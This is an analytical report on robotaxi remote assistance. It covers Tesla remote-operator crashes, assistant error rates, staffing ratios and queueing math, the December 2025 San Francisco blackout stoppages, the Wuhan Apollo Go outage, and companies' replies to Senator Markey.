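By September 2026, Tesla had reported five collisions that happened after a remote operator took control, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, which summarises an analysis by Electrek.

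| Date | City | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | A kerb, then a metal fence | 8 mph |
| January 2026 | Austin | A construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | Houston | A tree stump | Not given |
| August 2026 | Dallas | A parked SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026 | Austin | A dumpster | 1 mph |

In the July 2025 crash, an employee in the car could not get it to move. The remote operator took over, accelerated, turned left and drove over the kerb. Both August collisions happened in tight gaps, one between a concrete mixer and the SUV in Dallas and the other between a utility pole and the dumpster in Austin. Neither car in the August crashes was carrying passengers, and Engadget reported the same of the July and January crashes.

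These operators misjudged space, whereas the assistant on Oltorf Street misinterpreted something. A working collision check should catch a spatial error even at walking pace, so either Tesla's software was not guarding against obstacles while a person drove or it failed to detect these ones. Tesla's remote drivers are also more exposed when they make a mistake, because it results in a dent and a federal report.

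Tesla's reports on the two August collisions list the driver type as "Remote (Commercial / Test)". Waymo's report on the moped incident lists "None", which is accurate because nobody was driving remotely. Searching the crash data for remote operators will therefore find collisions like Tesla's two but miss any crash that began with bad advice from remote staff.

Tesla has not disclosed how often its operators take control. Five collisions in 50 takeovers would be alarming, and five in 50,000 would not.

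### The missing error rate

Robotaxi companies have not published how many answers their remote assistants give or what share are wrong, so the assistants' error rate is not publicly known.

The closest available figure for calculating an error rate is Peña's statement that Waymo's cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly", but it counts encounters, not questions to staff. If the cars have 5,000 encounters a week and ask staff about one in a hundred, staff answer about 2,600 such questions a year, and a single wrong answer that year would be an error rate of 0.04%. If the cars ask about one in a thousand, staff answer about 260 questions and the rate is 0.4%. Either rate would be a minimum, because other wrong answers may have gone unnoticed.

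Many such incidents would probably go unnoticed. The Austin passes came to light because the city's school buses carry cameras that record drivers who fail to stop. Education Week (2026) reported that these cameras had recorded 23 passes by Waymo cars by late January. In Atlanta, reports depended on somebody happening to see the car, according to Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. Bus cameras show only that a car passed, and only a federal investigation revealed that one of the Austin cars had asked a person first.

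So when a report of another failure does not mention remote staff, that is weak evidence that they were not involved. The NTSB is also reviewing cases in Austin in which vehicles drove past lowered railway crossing arms and one went the wrong way on the University of Texas campus. In November 2026 Waymo issued two software recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over junctions where people direct traffic, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The second recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions and something then blocked its view of the officer. Remote assistants may or may not have been consulted in these cases.

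Without a denominator, people can look at the same events and reach opposite conclusions. Waymo says its cars perform better around school buses than human drivers do, while Koopman's rough estimate is that they commit violations at perhaps ten times the human rate. Both claims concern the cars as a whole, for which there are at least some figures. There is even less data on the answers remote staff give.

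Waymo said in a November statement that it had received no citations since March 2026 (quoted by Reuters in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, The Straits Times). This is encouraging, but a citation requires a violation that somebody recorded and the police pursued. The count doesn't include cases where a remote assistant gives a wrong answer while the bus is already pulling in its stop arms.

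The companies could produce a better figure from records they already keep. A reviewer who had not seen the original answers could check a random sample of sessions and mark which answers were wrong. The companies would need to separate the results by type of question, because thousands of correct answers about whether a cabin is clean would otherwise hide a few wrong ones about buses. They would also need to count the two kinds of error separately, because saying a bus's signals are on when they are off wastes a few seconds, while saying they are off when they are on can send a car past children crossing the road.

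## How many vehicles can one remote assistant serve?

In February 2026, Waymo had about 43 cars for every remote assistant on duty, or roughly 14 to 23 counting only cars on the road. In 2023, Cruise reported one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. How many more cars each assistant could serve depends mainly on how often the cars need an answer and how long each answer takes.

### What Waymo's figures count

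On 17 February 2026 Waymo reported that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time, and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles driving over four million miles a week. That is about 43 vehicles per assistant, but the fleet count includes cars that are charging, parked or being washed. The 70 assistants include the senior staff of the Event Response Team.

Mileage gives a better measure. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, so the cars drive about 340 miles for each hour an assistant works. Waymo did not give an average speed. If its cars average 15 mph, including time at traffic lights, there are about 23 cars per assistant on duty. At 25 mph, there are about 14. These are weekly averages, and the ratio may be quite different at 5 pm on a Friday.

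Waymo would need at least 280 remote assistants to keep 70 on duty around the clock. A week has 168 hours, so staffing each desk takes four people working 42 hours each, the average at Aurora. Covering breaks, holidays and training would take more. *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* (King, 2026), an article about Waymo's depot workers, mistakes the 70 on duty for the total employed.

The fleet has grown since February. King put it at over 3,800 vehicles in September, and Waymo's November recall covered about 4,500, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Waymo does not appear to have updated its staffing figure. Dividing 4,500 cars by 70 assistants gives about 64 cars per assistant, but the two figures are nine months apart, and Waymo has probably hired more assistants since then.

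Human Progress, a website that publishes optimistic data about the world, argued that robotaxis can't be "just remote-controlled cars" because 70 people cover 3,000 vehicles. The argument still holds after correcting for parked cars, since nobody could steer even 14 cars at once. But the ratio doesn't show how often the cars need help, or how badly they would do without it.

### Cruise's ratio and its workload

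In November 2023, after the New York Times reported on Cruise's support staff, Kyle Vogt, then the company's chief executive, wrote on the forum Hacker News that its cars were "being remotely assisted (RA) 2-4% of the time on average". Newsio's *Cruise confirms robotaxis rely on human assistance every four to five miles* (2023), which republished a CNBC report, confirms that the comment was his. A spokeswoman added that a remote assistance session typically occurred every four to five miles and that Cruise had one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, according to Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*.

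These numbers are consistent with each other. If Cruise's cars averaged 12 mph, they took 20 to 25 minutes to drive four to five miles, and 2–4% of that time is 24 to 60 seconds. Schrank and colleagues' participants needed close to that long for simple requests in the laboratory.

These figures also indicate how busy the assistants were. Fifteen cars that each need help 2% of the time occupy one person for 30% of a shift, and 20 cars that each need it 4% of the time occupy one person for 80%. The true workload was probably lower. Teslarati's *Cruise CEO explains robotaxi fleet's human remote assistance system* reports that, according to Vogt, many sessions ended because the car solved its problem before anyone looked.

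The New York Times figure of 1.5 workers per vehicle covers Cruise's operations staff as a whole, not just its remote assistants. The original passage, quoted in intercst's forum post *Interesting GM Cruise robotaxi statistic*, refers to a "vast operations staff" for 400 cars and puts interventions 2.5 to 5 miles apart (the French summary cited earlier gave kilometres). At 1.5 workers per car, Cruise had about 600 people. Even if all 400 cars had been on the road day and night, one assistant per 15 to 20 cars would mean 20 to 27 on duty at a time, or roughly 80 to 110 employees across all shifts. Most of the 600 must have had other jobs, such as charging, cleaning and recovering cars.

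### A minimum ratio in China

Regulators can also set the ratio. According to the website Human Progress, Chinese authorities long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles on the road, out of concern for traffic safety and taxi drivers' jobs, but have since loosened the rule. The website did not cite the regulation, so the figure needs confirmation.

If it is right, staffing at the Chinese companies in those years shows little about their software. A company whose cars needed help once a day would have employed as many operators as one whose cars needed help every ten minutes. The figure also counts cars on the road, so the comparable Waymo figure is 14 to 23, not 43.

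### Fan-out

Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can attend to the "fan-out". In its simplest form,

N = T / h

where T is the average time from one request to the next by the same car, and h is the handling time, the time a request occupies the assistant. Suppose a car averages 12 mph and needs one answer every 20 miles. T is then 100 minutes. If an answer takes 30 seconds, N is 200.

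Fan-out assumes the assistant helps the cars one after another. In *Introducing ROADS*, workload rose steeply when one person had four cars waiting at once. A high fan-out is therefore realistic only if most cars need no help at any given moment.

Handling time matters as much as the interval between requests, though companies talk about it less. If software improvements halve the number of requests but the remaining ones take twice as long to handle, N stays the same. This could well happen because engineers tend to eliminate the simple cases first, as Motional did with static obstacles.

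A fan-out of 200 is also an upper limit that no company could operate at, because the assistant would have to work without pause and the requests would have to arrive one at a time.

### Why some requests have to wait

Suppose a company has 1,000 robotaxis on the road. Each hour, they drive a total of 12,000 miles and send 600 requests, which take 300 minutes to answer. That is enough work to keep five people busy for the full hour. If exactly five people were on duty, the queue would keep growing, because requests arrive irregularly and staff can't use the idle time in a quiet minute to answer requests that come later.

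Agner Krarup Erlang, a Danish engineer, solved this problem for telephone exchanges in 1917. His formula gives the share of requests that find everyone busy:

P(wait) = W / (S + W), where W = (aᶜ / c!) × c / (c − a)

Here a is the workload (enough to keep five people continuously busy), c is the number of people on duty, and S is the sum of aᵏ / k! for every whole number k from 0 to c − 1. With nine people on duty, W is about 12.1 and S is about 138.3, so about 8% of requests wait. The average delay for a request that waits is the handling time divided by the number of people on duty beyond five.

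| On duty | Requests that wait | Average delay for those that wait |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59% | 30 seconds |
| 7 | 32% | 15 seconds |
| 8 | 17% | 10 seconds |
| 9 | 8% | 7.5 seconds |
| 10 | 4% | 6 seconds |

With nine assistants on duty, each serves 111 cars, a little over half the fan-out. Each is therefore idle a little under half the time, which keeps waits short.

The acceptable wait depends on where the car is. A car at the kerb can easily wait 15 seconds, and seven assistants might then be enough. A car that has stopped in a live lane on a fast road should not wait at all, so a company would want to put it at the front of the queue.

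The formula assumes that every car waits until somebody answers. In practice, a blocked lane may clear first, and the car then withdraws its request. Slower staff therefore answer fewer requests, so the number answered depends partly on staffing, and a company could reduce it by hiring fewer people.

It also assumes that any assistant can take any request. Waymo's certification rules divide its staff into smaller groups. If the 600 hourly requests split evenly into two types and no assistant could handle both, each type would need six people to keep the share of requests that wait below 8%. The total would be 12 people instead of nine. Training everyone for both types would take longer but require three fewer people.

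Companies can also limit demand for assistance. According to its letter to Markey, Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are across its centres in real time. If they are too busy, it moves sessions to another centre, brings in more staff or makes fewer robotaxis available. The last option keeps waits for assistance down but loses some fares.

### Why a tenfold fleet needs less than tenfold staff

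Demand for help varies less, relative to fleet size, in a larger fleet, because an unexpected request from one car is often offset by another car not needing help when it might have. The table extends the same invented example, with enough people on duty that no more than about 8% of requests have to wait.

| Cars on the road | Continuous work | On duty | Cars per assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 people | 9 | 111 |
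| 10,000 | 50 people | 62 | 161 |
| 100,000 | 500 people | About 535 | 187 |

At first, a fleet ten times larger needs about seven times the staff. The next tenfold increase reduces staff per car much less, because there must always be enough people to handle the workload even if they all worked continuously. As a rule of thumb, the number of people needed beyond that minimum grows with the square root of the workload.

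A larger fleet alone probably won't let each Waymo assistant serve many more vehicles, because the company already pools its four centres and can shift work between them. Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026) describes a plan to reach 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027. At February's ratio, that fleet would need about 467 assistants on duty. To manage with far fewer, Waymo would need cars that request less help or staff who answer faster.

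The savings also leave assistants less time to rest between requests. With nine people and 600 requests an hour, each person gets a request about every 54 seconds and spends 30 seconds on it. With 62 people and 6,000 requests an hour, the interval shrinks to 37 seconds, which leaves seven seconds of rest. Hardly anyone could judge street scenes well at that pace for a whole shift. A careful company would use some of the savings to give assistants breaks, so the gain from size would be smaller than the formula predicts.

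All these figures apply only when cars need help independently of one another, not when a power cut or a flood stops many of them at once.

### Seventy people and very few stops

Waymo's staffing looks generous in light of California's data. The state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi services, publishes quarterly figures. Hubbard reported that Waymo's cars made 161,824 "remote assistance stops" in California over 33.3 million miles in the third quarter of 2026, or one every 206 miles.

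At this rate, the 340 miles that Waymo's cars drove per assistant-hour in February would include fewer than two stops an hour for each person on duty, or about 117 an hour across the fleet. Even if each stop took a full minute to handle, the work would keep only two of the 70 people on duty continuously busy.

Part of the explanation is probably that stops are only a fraction of the work. The term suggests that the count leaves out answers cars received while still moving. Waymo's assistants also check whether cabins are empty and clean. In February the fleet provided about 34 rides per assistant-hour, so one cabin check per ride would produce about 20 times as many requests as the stops do. The Event Response Team's cases are rarer but can take much longer than a minute, especially when a car has to be towed.

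Waymo may also keep people in reserve, because it needs enough staff for the busiest hour and for the loss of a whole centre. The comparison mixes a national staffing figure from February with a Californian stop rate from the summer, though that mismatch would have to be enormous to account for the whole gap.

Cruise counted every session its cars opened, including those that ended without a human answer. Its rate of one session every four to five miles therefore isn't directly comparable to Waymo's rate of one stop every 206 miles, and the difference doesn't show that Waymo's software is over 40 times better.

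### Do requests per mile fall as the software improves?

According to Waymo's letter to Markey, better software has "materially reduced" the number of help requests its cars make per mile. Waymo expects the decline to continue and plans its staffing accordingly. It gave no numbers, and none of the other six companies told Markey how often their cars need help.

The Californian figures don't show a decline. Hubbard found 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Waymo drove 18% more miles in the third quarter, so the total number of stops also rose by about 18%. But these figures cover only two quarters, while Waymo's claim concerns all requests over a longer period. Requests could be falling while stops stay level if cars are sending fewer requests while moving.

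The third quarter also had a different mix of driving. Rides fell by 3% while miles rose, because the cars spent more time empty. Stops therefore increased from about 3.3 to 4 per 100 rides. Empty driving may need less help, since the car doesn't have to pick up or drop off a passenger in a crowded street. If so, the number of stops per mile should have fallen even without better software. But Hubbard suggests that some of the empty cars were preparing new territory, where unfamiliar streets could have pushed the rate back up.

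Expansion can hide improvements in the software. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's only city has four stops per 1,000 miles, and a year of software work reduces this to three. Meanwhile, the company enters a second city, which has eight stops per 1,000 miles and accounts for a fifth of the driving. The overall rate is (0.8 × 3) + (0.2 × 8) = 4, the same as before. Despite the better software, the company needs a quarter more staff time, because it now drives a quarter more miles at the same rate of stops.

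Snow or heavy rain could have the same effect as a new city. Freeways probably have the opposite effect, since a car can drive many miles on them without meeting a double-parked van or a crowded pick-up area. Waymo's cars returned to California's freeways only partway through the third quarter and stopped using them again in November, so the fourth-quarter rate may rise even if the software is no worse.

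A fair test would track requests on the same streets over several years, counting motorways and bad weather separately. Waymo has the data for this, since it told Markey that it tracks requests by city and time of day. The CPUC's statewide totals aren't enough to answer the question, but they suggest that Waymo's workload in California is growing about as fast as its mileage.

A falling request rate can be a bad sign. Koopman argues in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* that measuring requests harms safety if managers press engineers to reduce them, because a car may then fail to ask when it should. Waymo's November recall, for example, involved cars entering closed freeway lanes. Infobae reported that 11 cars had done so since 1 October, but did not mention whether any had asked for help. A car that enters a closed lane without asking adds nothing to the request count. If Waymo's engineers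 make the cars more cautious around roadworks, requests per mile could well rise as the service becomes safer.

### What remote assistance costs

Waymo has not published what it pays its assistants, so this rough estimate assumes they earn $29 an hour, which King reports is the wage of contractors at Waymo's depots. At that rate, 11,760 hours a week would cost about $341,000. With 400,000 rides a week, that is 85 cents a ride, or 8.5 cents a mile. Supervisors, offices and benefits would raise the figure, and lower wages in the Philippines would reduce it. A driver on the same wage in a car averaging 15 mph would cost $1.93 a mile.

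At 20 cars per assistant, each car accounts for 5% of one assistant's wage. Doubling the ratio to 40 would save another 2.5% of the wage, or about 73 cents per car per hour at $29 an hour. Nearly all of the saving comes from removing the driver, which supports Vogt's view that Cruise had little to gain from reducing its 2–4% much further. A post on 4brad, *Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?*, likewise argued that Cruise's frequent requests did not damage its commercial prospects.

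Other support staff add more to a robotaxi company's labour costs than remote assistants do. Waymo's remote assistants worked about four hours a week for each car it owned. Cruise had 1.5 workers per car, which comes to 60 hours a week if each worked 40. Waymo's total may be lower, because Cruise was a much smaller company still testing its service, but someone still has to clean and charge every car. A company that wants to reduce its labour costs would do better to start with this depot work.

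A small cost per ride adds up in a large fleet. If 20,000 cars were as busy as Waymo's were in February and needed assistants at the same rate, the assistants' wages at $29 an hour would total about $118 million a year. That is enough to tempt managers to set the kind of target Koopman warns about, even though eliminating each request would save only a few cents.

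## What happens when many cars ask for help at once?

When one event makes many robotaxis request help at once, requests can arrive faster than remote assistants can answer them, and the waiting cars may block the road. This happened to Waymo during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when its stopped cars held up fire crews and an ambulance.

### Why average staffing says little

A single event can cause trouble for many cars at once. A power cut can darken many traffic lights, a storm can flood streets across a city, a fireworks display can fill the same few roads with traffic, and a software fault can stop every car that runs the same version. A company that staffs for an ordinary evening assumes instead that each car's trouble is unrelated to the others'.

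In a blackout, nearly every car in the area may need help at once, so a company that has used its size to employ fewer staff per car has less spare capacity to respond.

### A surge with nine assistants

The invented company from earlier has 1,000 cars on the road and nine assistants on duty. Each assistant can answer 120 requests an hour, so together they can answer 1,080. On a normal day, each car sends one request every 100 minutes, so the company receives 600 an hour.

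Now suppose a power cut makes each moving car send a request every 10 minutes, and each car stops until it gets an answer. At first the 1,000 cars send 6,000 requests an hour, and the queue grows quickly. But a stopped car sends no new requests, so the queue levels off when the cars still moving (M) send only as many requests as the assistants can answer:

6 × M = 1,080, so M = 180

The other 820 cars are standing still. The assistants answer 1,080 requests an hour, so they need 820 / 1,080 = 0.76 hours to get through them. Each car therefore stands for about 46 minutes between 10-minute drives.

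The backlog also builds fast. If the queue starts empty, about 520 cars are stopped after 10 minutes and about 780 after half an hour.

Even a much smaller surge would be too much for nine assistants, who can't keep 1,000 cars moving if each car needs help more often than about once every 56 minutes, a rate less than twice the normal one. To handle 6,000 requests an hour with normal waits, the company would need 62 assistants, as many as it would normally need for 10,000 cars.

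### The power cut in San Francisco

A fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E cut power to roughly a third of San Francisco and affected about 130,000 residents, according to Reuters' *Waymo to update software after San Francisco power outage snarls self-driving vehicles* (2025). Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the CPUC that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm.

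Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. Sometimes they also ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe and appropriate to proceed, and they wait for the reply. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks during its early deployment "out of an abundance of caution." The checks are useful because a signal that looks dark may only be hard to see, and a car that treats a red light as a four-way stop could pull out in front of crossing traffic.

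The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and had little trouble for the first few hours. The timeline below combines Waymo's filing with city records in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | Waymo's cars detect the first dark signals |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is in the way |
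| 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 5 pm | Requests climb far above normal and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance is sent out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:36 pm | Firefighters reach a fire near Grant Avenue, but a Waymo car blocks another unit on its way there |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
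| 6–8 pm | The city receives more reports of trouble with driverless cars than at any other time that day |

California counts a "stoppage event" when a car stands for at least two minutes and cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo logged 1,593 of them in the affected area, and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that staff or first responders had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases. It also reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted stoppages as cars. The 829 cars averaged nearly two stoppages each.

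Waymo reasonably cautioned that some of these stops were unrelated to dark signals, since cars also stop in ordinary congestion. But the published total counts a three-minute wait the same as a fifty-minute one, and the company declined to tell city supervisors how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

The city's transportation agency, SFMTA, identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transit vehicles, delaying one for 41 minutes. First responders documented moving stuck cars in at least four incidents, though Waymo knew of only two. SFMTA believes its count is too low because its staff were too busy to record everything.

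### The hotline jammed too

Waymo has a separate hotline for police, firefighters and ambulance crews. Between about 3 and 8 pm, the city's emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo later told the supervisors that the surge in remote assistance requests had also delayed answers to these calls. The delay was especially harmful because the dispatchers on hold knew which cars were blocking emergency vehicles.

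Waymo had some warning that the hotline was weak. During an earlier emergency in June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response.

### Why Waymo took an hour to suspend service

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's staff said they did not cancel trips immediately because they had wanted passengers to reach their destinations. PG&E's estimates of when power would return had also been too optimistic, according to The Voice of San Francisco. These were understandable reasons to wait at 5 pm. But in the invented example, half the cars have stopped within 10 minutes, so a company that waits to see whether a backlog will clear is likely to act too late.

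Cars remain on the streets after a company suspends rides. Reports peaked after the suspension, probably because cars still had to cross junctions where the traffic lights were out on their way to a depot or parking place. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back in waves. It resumed service the next day, except in areas still without power.

### Were there too few people?

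Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's explanation also implies that staff could not keep up, but its figures suggest that the number of assistants does not fully explain the stoppages.

If every one of the 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second answer, the answers would have taken about 58 hours of work, enough to occupy about five people for 11 hours. Even if half the crossings had fallen within one hour, about 29 people could have handled them. Two months later, Waymo reported having about 70 assistants on duty worldwide.

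Perhaps only some assistants were certified to handle this type of request, or each answer took much longer than 30 seconds. The gridlock would also have produced other requests, and assistants had other cities to serve. Waymo hasn't published the number of requests or the number of people who could answer them, so outsiders can't tell which of these factors mattered most.

### When the connection fails

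Before Waymo explained the backlog, some experts suspected that the blackout had cut mobile phone service between the cars and the remote centres, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Passers-by can't easily tell which problem a car has, since it stands still in either case. Adding assistants can shorten a backlog but doesn't help a car they can't reach.

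Cruise had this problem in August 2023, when about ten of its cars stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach district. The company said that a large music festival had strained the wireless network and delayed its connection to the cars.

Robotaxi companies say their cars can stop safely without a connection. But if a hundred cars lose their connection at the same moment, each needs a place to stop, and on a busy street some may have to stop in a traffic lane.

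### When the cars or their systems fail

The largest known stoppage outside the United States happened in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. At 8:57 pm, police began receiving reports that Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic officer who put the number at 100 or more. Baidu had more than 500 robotaxis in the city, according to TechRadar's *'I was stuck on the overpass with dump trucks all around me'*, so the failure may have stopped about a fifth of them.

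Some cars stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads instead of pulling over. A passenger named Lu told City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* that he was stuck for nearly two hours while lorries sped past on both sides. His video showed the car's help line repeatedly hanging up on him. Police reported no injuries, but online videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the robotaxis, according to Wang in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*.

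The police blamed a "system failure", which could mean a fault in the cars, in Baidu's servers or in the connection between them. A shortage of remote assistants is an unlikely cause, because it would not normally stop so many cars so abruptly. China then suspended new robotaxi licences and barred companies from adding cars to their fleets, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026).

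Remote advice also can't move a car with a flat battery. Over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026, some Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco, according to *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026). *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (Clark, 2026) attributes this to the holiday gridlock. A long wait for an answer could also drain a car that is already low on charge, which would then need a field crew as well as an assistant.

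During a flood, a car that stops at the edge of deep water can request help, but one that drives in may need towing. Waymo suspended service in six US cities in May 2026 after its cars drove on flooded roads (Semafor, *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding*, 2026). One car in Atlanta stood in water almost up to its headlights.

### Requesting fewer confirmations

After the power cut, Waymo built a way to mark a region as blacked out. Cars there receive this information and send fewer requests about dark signals. In the invented example, the backlog would disappear if the cars went back to one request every 100 minutes.

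But this removes a human check when the streets are unusually confusing. Police were directing traffic by hand at some San Francisco junctions that day, and a car that treated such a junction as a four-way stop could drive against an officer's signal. Power also returns to some streets before others, so a car programmed for dark signals may treat a working light as off if it can't detect the light clearly.

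How much dropping the check reduces safety depends on how often assistants tell a car to stay put. If they do so once in 10,000 requests, the change would have affected about one of the 7,000 crossings, compared with 140 if they do so once in 50. Waymo should have this figure but has not published it. A sensible compromise would be to keep requesting confirmation when a person is standing in the junction or the car's sensors give conflicting evidence.

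### One answer for many cars

An assistant who has just confirmed that the signals at a junction are dark shouldn't have to confirm it again for the next car. If each answer served ten cars, 6,000 requests an hour would need only 600 answers, which is the normal workload.

But sharing answers would also spread mistakes. The wrong answer about the school bus in Austin let one Waymo car proceed, but a shared wrong answer could do the same for every car that approached the same place. Shared answers would also go out of date when the power returned or a police officer arrived. The company could make them expire after a few minutes and use them only for facts about the junction, leaving each car to judge whether its own way is clear.

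### Helping the most urgent cars first

Waymo told the supervisors that it has since created a triage system for operational problems. A car blocking an ambulance should get help before an empty car at the kerb. An analysis published by Stanford CIS also noted that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, and that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first. Treating each car as a separate case could make this difficult.

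Priority rules don't shorten the queue. The invented company would still have 820 stopped cars, and passengers in the low-priority ones would wait longer than 46 minutes. The rules also depend on knowing which cars are in the way, so they won't work well if the dispatchers who have that information are on hold.

### Keeping people in reserve

The invented company would need 53 more assistants to keep waits normal during its surge. At the $29 an hour assumed earlier for Waymo's staff, the extra assistants would cost about $1.54 per car per hour, compared with 26 cents for the nine on duty. Few companies would pay that every day for an event that may happen once a year.

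On-call staff are cheaper, but they may need half an hour to reach a console, and most of the cars would have stopped by then. Moving work between centres, as Waymo and Zoox can, is faster and suits a local blackout, but it leaves fewer staff for other cities and doesn't help if a software fault hits every city at once. Employees with other jobs could also train to answer a few simple types of request, though they would have less practice than full-time assistants.

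### Taking cars off the road

A company can also withdraw cars, as Zoox does when its assistants are too busy. If the invented company kept only 100 cars in service during the blackout, those cars would send 600 requests an hour and face normal waits. Withdrawing the other 900 would remove much less transport than on a normal day, because only 180 of the 1,000 cars could be moving during the blackout anyway. Some riders would still go without a ride, perhaps when public transit had also stopped.

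Taking cars off the road works best before the trouble starts. Waymo reduced its Bay Area fleet ahead of a storm on 18 November 2026, then paused service around 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Several cars still got stuck and caused traffic jams, Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. The disruption would probably have been far worse with the full fleet on the road.

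A power cut comes without warning. Waymo now has an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead traffic signals, so staff can respond sooner. The alert should help if someone has the authority to withdraw cars immediately, even at the risk of losing fares to a false alarm.

### Parking without waiting for an answer

A car could also drop its request after a set time and park. Just as many cars would be waiting, but more of them would be at the kerb instead of in junctions. Passengers might have to get out far from their destinations, and someone would have to deal with the parked cars later.

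Parking is hard in a blackout because the nearest free space may be on the other side of the dark junction, and a car with other robotaxis in front and behind can't move at all. A car therefore does best to park when it learns that remote staff are slow to answer, before it reaches the junction.

San Francisco also has to plan for earthquakes. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require proof that robotaxis can handle one. An earthquake could cut the power, damage the roads and bring down the mobile network at the same time. Reserve staff and shared answers could not help a car that had lost its connection, so it would have to find a place to park, clear of emergency routes, on its own.

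## What have investigators and lawmakers asked, and what were they told?

Senator Edward Markey asked the widest range of questions about remote assistance, but he could not compel answers. None of the seven companies told him how often its cars get help. Federal and California agencies can demand records or restrict where a company's cars drive, but they have mostly used those powers to investigate particular failures, such as cars passing stopped school buses.

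### What Markey asked

On 3 February 2026, Markey sent each company 14 questions and asked for written answers within two weeks. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) released the letters. A senator acting alone cannot issue a subpoena, so the companies could choose what to answer.

Two questions matter most for judging the practice. Question 1(c) was how often remote sessions occur, per mile or per trip, and what proportion of them lead to human input that changes the car's plan. Question 2 was a request for details of every crash, disengagement or near miss in which remote assistance played a part.

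| Company | Date of reply | How often cars get help | Incidents involving remote assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 17 February | Withheld as a trade secret | Withheld as confidential |
| Aurora | 17 February | "Varies" | None described |
| May Mobility | 3 March | Withheld as confidential and not comparable | Withheld; referred to federal crash reports |
| Motional | 3 March | No figure | None |
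| Nuro | 3 March | No figure | No specific answer |
| Zoox | 3 March | No figure | Referred to federal crash reports |
| Tesla | 26 March | Question left out | Question left out |

Only Motional answered question 2 directly. Interiano repeated that Aurora's specialists do not operate its trucks, which doesn't rule out their giving bad advice. Nuro reported no at-fault incidents in 1.7 million autonomous miles, but did not mention whether remote staff had contributed to any other incident. Tesla's letter lists most of Markey's questions with an answer under each, but omits question 2. By then, Tesla's remote operators had already driven cars into a fence and a construction barricade in Austin.

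Zoox wrote that its federal crash reports would show whether remote staff had played any role in a reportable event. Those reports cover crashes, so they may never include a car that passes a school bus on bad advice from remote staff but hits no one.

Five weeks before the date of Waymo's reply, a remote assistant wrongly told one of its cars in Austin that a school bus was not signalling. Waymo withheld its incident records, citing commercial harm and national security. Two weeks after the reply, the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, made the exchange between the assistant and the car public. The NTSB limits what companies may release about its open investigations, so Waymo may not have been free to describe the case, but it did not give that as a reason.

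Markey had also compared remote assistants to aircraft dispatchers, who are regulated and share decisions about a flight with its captain. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations and a former naval aviator, replied that dispatchers monitor a flight throughout, while Waymo's assistants don't monitor a car that way. He is right about the difference, but it doesn't show that assistants need less regulation, since it also means they start with less context.

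### The argument over disclosure

The two main reasons Waymo gave for withholding its request rate were that the figure would give competitors "deep insights" into its engineering progress and growth plans, and that the raw number of requests is "not material" to understanding how well its software performs. May Mobility also called its rate commercially sensitive, and added that the number changes constantly and could be misleading because companies don't measure sessions in a standard way.

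These reasons conflict, since a number that reveals little about performance should be of little use to a rival. The companies could reply that a rival's engineers would know how to interpret it and the public wouldn't. That is plausible for a breakdown by city and time of day, which might show where Waymo is ready to expand, but much less convincing for one national figure a year.

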